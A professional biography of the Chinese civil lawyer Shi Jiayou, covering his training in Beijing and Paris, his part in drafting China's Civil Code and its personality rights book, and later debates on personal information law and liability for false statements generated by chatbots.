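# Shi Jiayou, civil and comparative lawyer at Renmin University: a professional biography

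## Legal training in Beijing and Paris, and a career at Renmin University

Shi Jiayou (石佳友) is a professor of law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He works on civil law, comparative law and European Union law, and holds doctorates from Renmin and the University of Paris I (Panthéon-Sorbonne). His first two books, from 2006 and 2007, are about codification, the gathering of a whole field of law into one systematic statute. China had no civil code when he wrote them. He took part in drafting the country's Civil Code, a single statute on private law, which the national legislature adopted in May 2020 and which came into force on 1 January 2021. More recently he has written on personal data and artificial intelligence.

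### Civil codes, and why China went without one

A civil code contains the basic rules for dealings between private persons: who owns what, when a contract is binding, who inherits, and who pays when one person injures another. The Chinese Code has 1,260 articles in seven books, on general provisions, property, contracts, personality rights (rights in one's own person, such as name, likeness and privacy), family, succession and torts.

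A country can have law on all these subjects without a code. Its legislature can pass a contract statute in one decade and a property statute in the next, and leave the courts to reconcile terms and principles that different drafters chose at different times. In *民法典的外部体系效益及其扩张*, a paper on what a code gains from its structure, Xie Hongfei argues that a code covers more ground than separate statutes do, that its rules fit together and depend less on anything outside the code, and that the law therefore becomes more binding and more stable.

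France's code of 1804 became the standard model for legislators in Europe, Latin America and Asia. According to Fauvarque-Cosson (2014), in *French Civil Code*, they also used it as a benchmark of drafting technique. This influence was partly intended. According to Cerqueira, in *Objectives and Crises of Codification of Private Law in France*, French codifiers wanted ordered, consistent rules that people could find and follow. They also had two political aims, which were to form one nation under uniform law and to keep French law attractive to other countries as a model.

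China turned to European codes under pressure from Western powers. The codes of imperial China dealt almost entirely with crime and administration, and officials handled civil disputes on criminal principles. As Western influence grew in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, foreign trade required legal certainty, and the Western powers assumed that only a European-style code could provide it, according to *Chinese Law, Influence of European Private Law* (Max-EuP 2012). The last imperial government drafted a civil code of 1,569 articles. The draft never took effect, but a history of the codification attempts in Xinmin Weekly (2020) traces its structure into the later code of the Republic. That structure was Pandectist, the German arrangement in which a general part comes first. French influence came more through people than through the structure of statutes. In *La place de l'enseignement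 du droit français dans la modernisation chinoise*, Zhu (2021) attributes it mainly to Chinese jurists who had studied in French law schools and took home ideas from French courts and scholars. Shi's legal training in Paris followed this precedent.

Wang Liwan's 2019 history of codification in the People's Republic, *中国法典编纂的初心与线索*, begins in 1949, when the Communist government abolished the Nationalist codes and promised a complete new system of law. Drafters started on a civil code in 1954 and by December 1956 had 525 articles, modelled on the Soviet Russian code of 1922. In *中国大陆制定民法典的几个问题*, Liang Huixing, a civil lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, blames the political movements that followed, including the Anti-Rightist Campaign, for stopping the work. A second group started in 1962 and had 262 articles by 1964. Its members were trying to move away from the Soviet model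 while also keeping their distance from capitalist codes, which, Xinmin Weekly notes, left them with no clear model.

The third attempt ran from 1979 to May 1982 and reached a fourth draft, which had 465 articles. This time economic reform stood in the way. Jin Ping, a civil lawyer who worked on all three drafts, recalled that society and the economy were changing too fast to settle so broad a statute. The leadership decided to go from "wholesale to retail", legislating on each subject when it was ready. The first result was the General Principles of the Civil Law, an outline statute passed on 12 April 1986. China still had no full civil code when Shi took his first law degree ten years later.

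Work on a civil code resumed while Shi was a student. In January 1998 Wang Hanbin, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, asked five civil law professors whether the conditions for a code now existed, and all five said yes. A working group of nine met that March and, by Liang's account, agreed to produce a unified contract law first, then a property law within four or five years, and then the code itself by 2010. The code was not adopted until 2020.

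Chinese jurists also disagreed about whether they needed a full code. One camp wanted a loose, "federal" code that bound the existing statutes together and would have been quick to make and easy to amend. In *中国民事立法体系化之路径* (2008), Wang Liming, a senior civil lawyer at Renmin, set out the opposing case, which was by then the majority view. Wang argued that separate statutes lead to inconsistency in the basic values of private law, and that a compilation puts the texts side by side without making them complete or coherent. He concluded that only codification produces a system, though legislators would still have to work out how the code and the remaining statutes fit together.

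### Degrees

The dates of Shi's education come from the University of Macau's copy of his *Curriculum Vitae*, which is undated but has no entries later than 2007. He earned a bachelor's degree in law at Renmin in 1996 and a Chinese lawyer's certificate in 1997. In 2000 he completed a master's degree in civil and commercial law at Renmin and took part in "Law in Europe", an exchange programme with Paris I. He earned a doctorate in comparative law in Paris in 2005, with the highest mention and a grant towards publication, and a second doctorate, in civil and commercial law, at Renmin in 2006.

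Shi's doctoral years in Paris were a good time to study codification, because France was still revising its own codes. In 2004, the bicentenary of the French Civil Code, he translated into Chinese an assessment of the code's two centuries, Jean and Royer's *The French Civil Code* (2004), for a law journal that Renmin publishes. Two years later he wrote an article on the meaning of the celebrations. Cabrillac (2005), in *Les enjeux de la codification en France*, described great enthusiasm for codification among officials and scholars, after fifty years in which France had renewed much of its law through codes, overhauled its codes on crime and civil procedure, and renovated part of the Civil Code. Rass-Masson, in *The French Civil Code After Its Bicentenary (2004–2023)*, dates the latest phase of renewal from 2004 and counts European Community law and human rights law among the pressures behind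 it.

Comparative law, the subject of the Paris degree, is the study of how different legal systems answer the same question. The French textbook *Droit comparé* follows the comparatist Rodolfo Sacco in holding that it is a simplification to speak of "the rule" in any country. Several components, which Sacco called formants, make up the law on a point, and they vary with the people involved. A comparatist has to consider all of them, including those that the country does not officially recognise as sources of law.

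This matters when a country borrows a code, because it can adopt the text without the habits of the judges and scholars who made it work. Piquet (2005), in *Un code à décoder*, raised a similar question about China in the year Shi finished in Paris. Chinese legislators had relied largely on legal transplants, rules taken from foreign systems, since 1978, and a draft civil code had gone before the National People's Congress on 24 December 2002. The foreign influence on the project was clear, but it was less clear what a code would mean in Chinese conditions.

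### The books on codification

The French law publisher LGDJ published Shi's dissertation in Paris in 2006 as *La codification du droit civil chinois au regard de l'expérience française*, volume 473 of its private law series. The 451-page book examines the making of a Chinese civil code in light of the French experience and has a preface by the French jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty. The editors of the French encyclopaedia Universalis later included it in their reading list on Chinese law. In 2007, Law Press in Beijing published Shi's second book, in Chinese, on the methodology of civil codification.

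Shi gives explicit views on how to write a code in an article from the same period, *Civil Code and Discretionary Power of Judges* (2007). It discusses how much a code should spell out, which every drafter must decide. A drafter can give a buyer fourteen days to complain of a defect, or can write a general clause, such as one that requires both parties to act in good faith and leaves the rest to the courts.

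In Shi's view, general clauses and judicial discretion depend on each other. The clauses are broad and abstract, which keeps a code open to situations its drafters did not foresee. Courts can use them to fill a gap, correct a result or develop new law, but only if judges have the discretion to do so. Shi adds that any code will contain omissions, oversights and even mistakes, and that judicial interpretation is the most effective remedy. Drafters who try to constrain judges with detail therefore make the code less adaptable and cause it to age faster.

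He thought the old dispute over whether judges may make law at all was settled. He worried that legislation was becoming more technical, and that each added detail left judges less to interpret. He concluded that China's future civil code should give them ample institutional room.

The wider a clause, the harder it is for two parties to know before a lawsuit what it requires of them, and certainty is one of the main things a code is meant to provide. The argument also assumes that judges will use their discretion well, which depends more on the courts and their independence than on drafting. Xie would have drafters choose between general clauses, provisions with fixed conditions and more elastic ones according to subject matter. He warns against both too much abstraction and too much detail, whereas Shi in 2007 saw the danger mainly in detail. Both reject the idea that a good code answers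 every question in advance, so their disagreement is probably one of degree.

### Early work on Europe

Shi was publishing on Europe before he finished his studies in Paris. His University of Macau CV lists two articles in the *Journal of European Studies* of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The first, from 2004, examines the French constitutional system through that year's regional elections. The second, from 2005, takes a broader view of Europe, discussing "post-modern Europe" and its implications for China.

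Shi's translations are firmer evidence of his interest in EU law. In 2007 his Chinese translations of two French-language works on the subject were published in Macao: Joël Rideau's *Droit institutionnel de l'Union et des communautés européennes* (4th ed., 2002), on the Union's institutional law, and Jean-Victor Louis and Thierry Ronse's *L'ordre juridique de l'Union européenne* (2004), on its legal order. Translating them meant finding Chinese terms for the Union's institutions and legal instruments, which is slow work and requires closer attention to the detail of the law than writing an essay on what Europe means. By then he listed EU law as one of his three research fields, with comparative law and international commercial law, and sat on the council of a national association for European law.

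### Posts at Renmin and abroad

Few of Shi's appointments can be dated exactly. He was an associate professor at Renmin by December 2007, when his article on judges was published with that position listed under his name. He was also a researcher at the university's base for civil and commercial law. His CV from about the same time also lists him as assistant dean and coordinator of cooperation with Europe. Outside the university, he chaired the Chinese section of the Association Henri Capitant, a French-based association of jurists, and presided over a forum of French-speaking jurists in China. He had already been a visiting professor at Paris II (Panthéon-Assas), at Montpellier I and at Can Tho in Vietnam.

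The University of Geneva's profile *Professor SHI Jiayou* dates from 2016 or later, because it mentions his place on expert committees formed that year for the Civil Code. It still lists him as an associate professor. By then he was also executive director of Renmin's national research centre for civil and commercial law and director of its centre on the legal systems of French-speaking countries. The profile lists four books, some forty articles, and visiting or co-supervising posts at Paris II, Paris VIII, Perpignan, Toulouse, Ottawa and Laurentian University in Canada. An undated author note on Shi and Wang Liming from the Dutch bookseller Donner lists Shi as a professor with the same two directorships, and adds Geneva to the visiting posts.

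Shi was certainly a full professor by 10 October 2024, when he spoke at a Paris conference on the Chinese Civil Code. The programme, Association Henri Capitant's *Le Code civil chinois* (2024), lists him as a professor at Renmin and a co-drafter of the Code. If the Geneva profile gives his rank correctly, he was promoted at some point in the eight years or so before the conference. The organisers assigned Shi the general presentation of the Code, in a half-hour session he shared with Rémy Cabrillac. Cabrillac had written about France's enthusiasm for codes in the year Shi took his Paris doctorate.

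## Work on the Chinese Civil Code and personality rights

The organisers of the Paris conference described Shi as a co-drafter of the Civil Code. Many people could be described that way, and few of them had any power over the final text. Shi's documented role dates from 2016, when the China Law Society, an official association of jurists, formed expert committees to draft new sections of the Code. The University of Geneva lists him as a member of the committees for contract law and personality rights. China already had a statute on contracts but none on personality rights, and civil lawyers had argued for more than a decade over whether these rights should have their own book in the Code.

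### From the 2014 decision to the 2020 vote

The Communist Party ordered the new attempt at a civil code in 2014. Much of its content already existed in separate statutes. NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session: A Guide to China's Civil Code* (2020) lists eight of them, from the Marriage Law of 1980 to the Tort Liability Law of 2009.

In March 2015 the Legislative Affairs Commission, which prepares bills for the standing committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), set up a group to coordinate the drafting of the code. *民法总则草案今日亮相*, a 2017 article on the news site Huanqiu, lists the group's outside members as the supreme court, the chief prosecution office, the legislative office of the central government, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Law Society. In June 2016 the standing committee's party group took the plan to the Party leadership, and Xi Jinping chaired the meeting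 that approved it in principle. Shen Chunyao, the head of the commission, gave this account in his 2018 speech introducing the draft books, *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明*.

Legislators planned to pass the general part first, with the principles and definitions that apply throughout private law, and then write the other books. The standing committee first discussed the general part on 27 June 2016. The draft drew 70,227 comments over three readings, and the NPC passed it in March 2017 as the General Provisions of the Civil Law.

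The standing committee received all six remaining books in August 2018 and considered them in batches at five sessions between December 2018 and October 2019. In a second report, *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》修改情况和《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》编纂情况的汇报* (2019), Shen listed three readings of the books on personality rights, family and torts, and two of those on property, contracts and succession. Officials merged these books with the General Provisions in December 2019. The NPC adopted the whole Code on 28 May 2020, about two months after the target date Huanqiu had reported in 2017.

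### What the expert committees could decide

The Legislative Affairs Commission led the work on the six books, and the China Law Society was one of five bodies that took part. The commission also drew on proposals from NPC deputies, field visits, studies of foreign legislation and opinions from local congresses, so anything Shi's committees wrote was one of many contributions.

Later changes came from inside the legislature. After the second or third reading of each book, the commission posted the text online for public comment and held meetings in Beijing with central departments and academics. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee then met on 27–29 November 2019 to review the books, and revised them based on standing committee members' comments. Senior people from the participating bodies attended without a vote.

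An expert committee could therefore draft articles, justify them and object to those drafted by others, but it could not decide whether an article entered the Code, or even whether the Code would include a book on the subject. This makes it hard to attribute any one article to any one member.

Scholars could still have influence because the legislature depended on them. In *民法典学者建议稿信息结构及其参与者的社会网络*, Zhang Hongtao, a law professor at Southeast University, examined two model codes drafted by academics, one under Liang Huixing and the other under Wang Liming. Zhang argues that the legislature spent too little on drafting, so it turned to scholars with whom it already had strong ties and tried to build its own draft out of theirs. In Zhang's account, those scholars were also short of money and recruited people much like themselves. Their teams relied on Western law, which was cheap to look up,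 and did less research into Chinese society.

Zhang was writing about the model codes, and the 2016 committees may have worked differently. If they followed the same pattern, Shi was well placed, because he worked at the same Renmin research centre as Wang and could read French and EU law in the original. He would also have added to the imbalance that Zhang complains of.

### What personality rights are

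A personality right protects something that is part of a person, such as the body or a good name, while a property right protects something the person owns. Article 990 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers life, bodily integrity, health, name, trade name, likeness, reputation, honour and privacy. If a clinic uses a patient's photograph in an advertisement without asking, it violates her right to her likeness, even if she loses no money.

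Article 990 also protects other interests of natural persons that arise from personal liberty and human dignity. Shi had defended this kind of general clause in 2007.

China's earlier codifiers put personality rights in several places, as Yi Jiming recounts in *人格权立法之历史评析* (2013). The last imperial draft had a section on them in its general part, with further protection in the law of obligations, which includes the duty to compensate for injury. The Republic's drafters dropped the section and relied mainly on the law of obligations. The General Principles of 1986 then gave personal rights a section separate from the rules on legal capacity and liability. When work began on the new Code, there were therefore Chinese precedents for both alternatives to a separate book, which were to put these rights in the general part or in the law on compensation.

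### The dispute over a separate book

The fourth book of the 2002 draft code covered personality rights. Yin Tian reported in *论人格权的本质* (2003) that supporters considered it an original Chinese contribution to codification. Opponents, including Liang Huixing, thought the book confused personality rights with other civil rights and broke the internal logic of the code. Wang Liming answered three of their objections in *人格权制度在中国民法典中的地位* (2003), while conceding that each had some merit.

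Some opponents relied on precedent. China belongs to the civil law tradition, in which personality rights have no independent place, above all in the German code. Wang replied that these rights had developed mostly in the twentieth century, especially after the Second World War, so older codes were a poor guide to how much space they needed. This is a good answer because it shows that China needed more rules than the German code had, though a longer chapter in the general part could also have held them.

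Liang's side also argued from logic that personality rights are part of being a person in law, since nobody acquires a right to life after birth the way they acquire a house. They concluded that the rules belonged in the general part, next to those on natural persons and their legal capacity. Wang denied that rules on legal capacity could cover the subject. In the example of the clinic's patient, the advertisement injures her right to her likeness, but she can still sign contracts and own property as before. Peng Chengxin and Li Dongyu later based their defence of the enacted book on this distinction between legal personality and personality rights, in *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达* (2025).

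Yin's objection went further than either side's. He argued that a natural person's standing comes directly from the constitution, not from civil law, and that jurists had diminished it by treating it as one private right among others. He also held that companies and other organisations have no personality rights. The legislature did not accept this last claim, and Article 990 includes the right to a trade name, which belongs to organisations.

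The remaining objection was that personality rights matter in practice only when someone violates them, so tort law is enough. Wang answered that tort law could not replace rules on the rights themselves. Fang Shaokun and Cao Xiangjian developed the point in *《民法典人格权编（草案）》的贡献与使命* (2019), where they praised the draft for setting out the rights positively and defended a separate book as a way to fix their boundaries. This seems to be the strongest part of the case, because people need to know whether they can donate an organ or end a licence to use their photograph even when nobody has done anything wrong, and a book on torts is not a natural place for those rules.

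By 2015 both camps had stated their positions many times, and the argument had moved to the legislature's offices, where Xinmin Weekly describes a fierce debate on 15 September of that year. In March 2017 the official list of planned books named contracts, property, torts, family and succession, followed by "等", which can mean "and so on". The official explanation did not mention personality rights, and Liang took this as a rejection. Supporters of a separate book pointed to the "等" and said the question was still open.

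Supporters at Renmin were already drafting a law on personality rights. In 2016 Yang Lixin and Hu Yan published *《中华人民共和国人格权法》建议稿及立法理由书*, a complete draft with reasons for its provisions, which built on the fourth book of the 2002 draft. The China Law Society formed Shi's committee on the subject in the same year, and its members were preparing articles for a part of the Code that the legislature had not agreed to include.

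At a seminar on a proposed text in 2017, the supreme court and the chief prosecution office openly backed a separate book on personality rights. The report to the Party's national congress that autumn mentioned personality rights alongside personal and property rights. The draft books released in August 2018 included one on personality rights, between those on contracts and family. Fang and Cao note that this surprised many people. The academic arguments had changed little since 2003, which suggests that the support of the courts and the Party was decisive.

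Meng Qinguo wrote in *论人格权的伦理价值* (2019) that opponents went on to criticise the draft almost article by article. He found prejudice and emotion in some of this criticism but thought much of it deserved attention. He called the book the Code's only Chinese creation, but also rather crude, with unclear aims, vague reasoning and unbalanced content in places. He blamed scholars, who in his view had not yet worked out what personality rights were for. At a meeting in Renmin's law school, thirty or forty younger academics argued over euthanasia, the disposal of human remains and how to prohibit sexual harassment.

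### Where Shi stood

Shi publicly supported the separate book. In May 2020, a week before the vote, he told the state broadcaster CGTN that the book was a major development and innovation and would deepen the protection of personal dignity. The China Daily journalist Zhang Yangfei quoted him in *Draft civil code emphasizes personality rights* (2020). The CGTN interview is weak evidence of what he argued in committee, because he was discussing a draft he had worked on, with an outlet that presents China to foreigners, after the legislature had settled the question.

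Shi's chapter in an English collection, Routledge's *Chinese Law of Personality Rights I*, sounds more critical. Judging by its title, it covers the relation between human rights and personality rights, and "deficiencies" in the General Provisions of 2017, which had only a few short articles on personality rights. If those articles were deficient, the legislature had a reason to treat the subject more fully elsewhere, which fits Shi's later support for the Civil Code's book on personality rights. The chapter's other topic is the border Yin had drawn in 2003 between human rights, which people hold chiefly against the state, and personality rights, which they can assert against a newspaper or a neighbour.

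Shi had written his Paris dissertation on what China could learn from French codification. The French code gives personality rights no prominent place, yet he supported the Chinese arrangement, which Peng and Li call unique among the world's civil codes. He evidently thought China could learn from the French code without copying its plan.

He continued to lecture and write on the Code after its adoption. On 29 November 2020 he spoke at Wuhan University on the legislative technique of the personality rights book (Wuhan University Law School, *Lecture 26 of Luojia Civil and Commercial Law Forum*, 2020). In 2021 he and Gao Limei published an article on property, *《民法典》对产权保护的完善与发展*. They credit the Code with better rules on establishing, transferring, sharing and using property, and on remedies for interference with it. They understand property broadly, to include debts, shares and intellectual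 property, and want further work on business assets, household livelihoods, natural resources and digital property.

Fairness is their central principle, and they think it should apply not only between the parties to a transaction but also between generations, across regions and with regard to history. This is an ambitious use of private law. A judge can compare what a buyer and a seller each gave up, but weighing either one's interests against those of people not yet born is much harder. A principle this broad leaves a great deal for the court to decide.

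### One provision: the definition of privacy

In the CGTN interview, Shi singled out the book's treatment of privacy. He said protecting privacy in an information society was a challenge for the whole world and presented the draft as a Chinese answer. The definition of privacy had changed in the nine months before he spoke.

The version that the standing committee published in August 2019 contained China's first statutory definition of privacy, according to WilmerHale's *China's Draft Civil Code to Extend Privacy Protection* (2019). Article 811 defined privacy as the private space, activities and information that a person does not want others to know about, and prohibited violating it by spying, intrusion, leaks or public disclosure.

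Under this wording, privacy is a kind of secrecy, but some intrusions have nothing to do with secrets. A salesman who telephones a family every night at two o'clock intrudes on their private life without learning anything about them, and a lawyer would have to strain the August text to cover his calls.

The May 2020 draft closed most of this gap by adding private life itself to the definition of privacy, alongside space, activities and information. It also prohibited intrusion through telecommunications. Article 1032 of the enacted Code keeps the addition and protects the peace of a person's private life, so the family can now object to the calls themselves.

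Shi praised the privacy rules in general terms but did not comment on this change in the interview. The definition still has a weakness because it depends partly on whether a person wants to keep a space or fact from others. People can want to hide almost anything, including a debt from a lender, so courts will have to decide which of these wishes deserve protection.

### The English books with Wang Liming

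Shi and Wang Liming presented the new law to foreign readers in a two-volume collection from Routledge. The first volume, *Chinese Law of Personality Rights I*, came out in July 2022 and the second in September. Routledge lists nine chapters in the first: three by Yang Lixin, two each by Wang and Zhang Xinbao, and one each by Shi and Sun Ruojun. They cover the reasons for giving personality rights a separate book in the Civil Code, its relation to tort liability, the move from privacy to personal information, and the effects on family law.

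The volume mostly presents the winning side's case. One of Yang's chapters replies to opponents of the separate book, but Liang has no chapter of his own to set out the objections. A reader who knows the dispute only from this volume will probably underestimate the opposition.

The last three of the seven chapters in *Chinese Law of Personality Rights II* (Wang and Shi, 2022) assess successive drafts of the legislation and propose amendments to articles with faults or omissions. One covers the "progress and limitations" of the third-reading draft, and another is called "The Last Opportunity for the Improvement of Personality Right Legislation". The contents list does not attribute these chapters, so they show that Shi was willing to publish criticism of the drafts as an editor, but he may not have made these arguments himself.

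Another chapter in that volume is about separating a claim based on a personality right from a claim for compensation in tort. The patient in the clinic's advertisement might want the clinic to take down her picture, pay her, or both. If the personality right claim is independent of the tort claim, she should not have to prove a loss to get the picture removed. In *The Three Myths of Tort Law in the Chinese Civil Code*, Jiang finds that the Code is unclear on whether personality rights are an independent basis for a claim, and links the confusion to the decision to regulate them outside tort law.

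*Comparative Perspectives on the Book on Personality Rights*, a chapter in an academic collection, gives a more favourable picture, contrasting the Code's systematic treatment with the piecemeal and haphazard way other countries have developed these protections. Peng and Li add that the personality rights book changed the substance of the law as well as its arrangement. Their examples include the general protection of dignity, injunctions against violations, and rules on damages that vary with the circumstances. A systematic structure does not answer Jiang's objection, which concerns how these parts work together. If the Code's text leaves the patient's claim uncertain, the courts will have to settle it.

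## From personal information law to artificial intelligence

The last chapter of the Code's personality rights book is about privacy and personal information. Six of its articles treat personal information as a private interest that a person can defend in court. In August 2021, fifteen months after adopting the Code, the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). It overlaps with much of that chapter, but also puts regulatory duties on those who handle personal data and makes it easier to sue them. Chinese lawyers had to work out how the two statutes fit together, and harder cases have since arisen from generative AI.

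Ten web searches found no article, talk or interview by Shi on personal information law or AI, so his position on these questions is not known, and the opening description of him as a recent writer on both subjects is unconfirmed. Such texts may well exist. The closest evidence is his 2020 CGTN interview on privacy and the collection he edited with Wang Liming, in which his own chapter is on human rights. His University of Geneva profile does not mention AI, but it could be almost ten years old.

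### Personal information in the Code

The first draft of the Code's general part, from June 2016, did not mention personal information. That August Xu Yuyu, a school-leaver, died after telephone fraudsters obtained her data and took her university fees. The second draft, in November, included a provision on personal information. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), an article on where personal information protection belongs in the law, Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences credits the case with this addition.

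The legislators did not call this protection a right. Other chapters of the personality rights book have titles such as "the right of likeness", but the last is called "the right to privacy and personal information protection". Cheng Xiao, a civil lawyer at Tsinghua University, explains in *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展* (2020) that some scholars and government departments feared a "right to personal information" would give people too much control over their data and hold back the digital economy. Wang Liming had repeatedly argued for calling it a right.

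Cheng thinks the fear was mistaken, because no country lets people exclude everyone else from their personal information as they could from a house they own. He cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, under which the right to data protection is not absolute. Still, he thinks the legislature was sensible to avoid the argument. He cares about what people can do, and the Code lets them consent to the use of their information, inspect and copy it, have errors corrected, and have it deleted if someone handles it unlawfully.

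The Code also sets different conditions for different kinds of information. If a fitness app wants a user's email address and her medical records, then in Cheng's reading her general acceptance of the app's privacy policy can cover the address. The records are private information, so the company needs her explicit consent to that particular use, and if she is a child her parents cannot simply give it for her. A company does not normally need consent to copy information that someone has lawfully made public, such as a teacher's telephone number on his own website, unless he has refused or the use harms one of his major interests.

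Critics of the consent rule point out that hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and that people who refuse usually lose the service. Cheng replies that the rule still gives a court something definite to check, namely whether the company told people what it was doing and obtained their agreement. This is a fair defence of the rule as a basis for lawsuits, but a weaker argument that it protects people who never sue, since a company can comply with a long notice that nobody reads.

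The drafters borrowed the GDPR's broad use of "processing", which covers everything from collecting data to publishing it. They did not adopt its distinction between a controller, who decides why and how to process data, and a processor, who does the work on the controller's behalf. The second draft of the personality rights book used "information holder" and the third used "information controller", but the final text uses only "processor", for both roles. If a hospital hires a firm to digitise its files, both are processors under the Code, whereas under the GDPR the hospital would be the controller and the firm the processor.

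### What the PIPL added

The PIPL, China's first comprehensive statute on personal information, came into force on 1 November 2021. In lecture slides titled *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, Wang Liming describes its private-law rules as special law and the Code as general law. This means a court looks first at the PIPL and turns to the Code for what the PIPL leaves out. In *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* (2021), Wang and his Renmin colleague Ding Xiaodong call the Code the foundation of the PIPL and want courts to apply the two together.

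One change widened the definition of personal information. Under the Code, information counts if it can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other data. The PIPL also includes information that relates to someone already identified or identifiable. A shop's record that a known customer bought sleeping pills may not help identify him, but it relates to him. Wang Liming defends the wider test, arguing that such data can affect people greatly without containing their name, address or telephone number.

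The PIPL also dealt with some matters the Code had left open. In 2020 Cheng proposed leaving special rules for sensitive information, such as fingerprints and religious beliefs, to the coming statute, and the PIPL included strict ones. He also reported a dispute over data portability, a GDPR right that lets people take their data from one service to another. Opponents said it would be costly for companies and let competitors take their data. Supporters thought that without it large companies could lock in their users and keep out new companies. The legislature sided with the supporters. Wang Qinghua, of Beijing Normal University, includes portability among the PIPL's rights in *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022).

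The PIPL is also more favourable to claimants on fault. In an ordinary claim for compensation, the injured person has to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. When a processor infringes someone's interests in personal information, the PIPL presumes that the processor was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

### A private right or a public one

Scholars who accept that the statutes work together still disagree about what kind of right they protect. Zhou thinks the trouble began when civil lawyers put personal information next to privacy and tried to describe it in terms of private rights. He considers control over one's information a new public-law right that a dedicated statute has to create. Cheng disagrees, arguing that public rules on data exist to protect people and their property, so the interest behind them is private. In his view, even a government office is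 a person's equal when it processes that person's data.

That last claim is hard to accept when the office can demand the data. A taxpayer can refuse to tell a shop her income, but she can't refuse to tell the tax authority. Zhou's account also has a difficulty, because a regulator can fine a clinic that leaks a patient's records, but the patient still needs her own claim to get any money.

There was also disagreement within Shi's own law school. Two years before the Code, Ding argued in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (2018) that private law often fails to protect people when companies collect their data on a large scale. He denied that foreign laws give individuals a right over their information that is enforceable against everyone, and he thought it had public value for information to circulate. He wanted to revive private claims by modelling them on consumer law, which does not assume that the two sides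 have equal power, and to leave the wider risks to public regulation.

Wang Qinghua reads the PIPL much as Zhou had hoped, as a statute that creates public-law rights, but thinks it also works together with the Code. This seems the most workable view, because a regulator can order a company to change how it handles everyone's data, which a single claimant would struggle to achieve, and a court can compensate the person who suffered the loss. Shi's support for the personality rights book could suggest sympathy for Cheng, but a supporter of the book could also accept the PIPL's public side, so it doesn't show whether he agrees with Wang.

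### AI at Renmin and in Shi's French network

*人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018), by Shi's longtime collaborator Wang Liming, urged the drafters of the Civil Code to respond to AI while leaving room for the technology to develop. In 2026 Wang convened a theme section on the Code and AI in a Guangdong social science journal and contributed *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对*, an article on the harms that generative AI can cause and how the law should respond. It is not known whether Shi took part in the section, and their work together is not a good enough reason to attribute Wang's views to Shi.

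The Association Henri Capitant, whose Chinese section Shi once chaired, held an international meeting on AI in South Korea in June 2025. Its questionnaire on civil liability used the definition of an AI system from the EU's 2024 AI Act. Wei Lin, an associate professor at Zhongnan University, was the national rapporteur for China and wrote the *Rapport chinois* (2025), though Shi's background in EU law would have made him an obvious choice. Shi's views on the EU Act and on whether China should have its own AI statute remain unknown.

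### A chatbot that invents a crime

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Chen, a schoolteacher, and it replies that a court convicted him of embezzlement. There was no such case. Chen wants the company that runs the chatbot to correct the story and pay him compensation.

Under fault liability, Chen has to prove that the chatbot produced the statement, that it injured his reputation, that he suffered harm as a result, and that the company was at fault. Fault is difficult to prove because the company holds most of the evidence, and Chen cannot see how it tested the model or what it did to stop false accusations against real people. His best evidence may be a complaint that the company ignored, because from then on it knew about the problem.

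Under presumed fault, Chen still has to show what the chatbot wrote and that it harmed him, but he does not have to prove that the company failed to take proper care. The company has to prove that it did take proper care, for example with records of its tests, its filters and its response to his complaint, and Chen loses if it succeeds.

Strict product liability would make the company's care irrelevant. Chen would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his loss. The company would probably object that a chatbot's answer is not a product in the way a car or a kettle is, and that one false sentence does not make the whole system defective. If a court rejected both objections, the company could be liable for false statements that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

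Zhu Xiaofeng, of the Central University of Finance and Economics, considers cases like Chen's in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026). Zhu would presume fault where the defendant infringes as a processor of personal information and otherwise require the claimant to prove it. He wants to protect people without stifling generative AI, and his scheme does not include strict liability. He also warns that causation is especially hard to prove in these cases, and a presumption of fault would not help Chen prove it.

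Much therefore depends on whether the company is a processor of Chen's information. The company could argue that it never held a record of a conviction, because Chen was never convicted. Chen could answer that the chatbot attached the crime to his name, and that the PIPL covers information relating to an identifiable person. The statute's definition does not require the information to be true. Chen seems to have the better argument, because a false report of a conviction can damage him as much as a true one.

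He could also use his right to have errors corrected. Cheng argues that people should ask the processor first and go to court only if it refuses without good reason, so that the right does not become a burden on companies. This works well for a wrong date of birth in a customer file. But a chatbot writes each answer afresh, so deleting one answer does not guarantee that the next user won't read the same story.

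Shi does not choose between these rules in any text found so far. His 2007 article on judges does not show which he prefers, because someone who wants courts to have wide discretion could support any of the three.

Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes over harm caused by AI, such as defamatory statements invented by chatbots. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on how to assess liability in such disputes, but the guidance left questions about copyright and model training unsettled.

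Even if Chen wins, he may not receive much. Xu Wei, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, argues for modest damages in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025). Xu regards the provider's fault as negligence when a chatbot generates a false statement, and the statement often does not spread far because it appears in a conversation with one user. He would usually award nothing for emotional distress and would not order an apology. The company could instead send a correction to the users who saw the statement, or publish one on a dedicated page.

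A correction sent to the right people might help Chen more than a small payment. But his loss could be large even if few people read the story. If the only user who read it was a head teacher deciding whether to hire him, he could have lost the job because of it. Xu would not make the provider pay for downstream harm from the generated content, so Chen might have to bear that loss himself.
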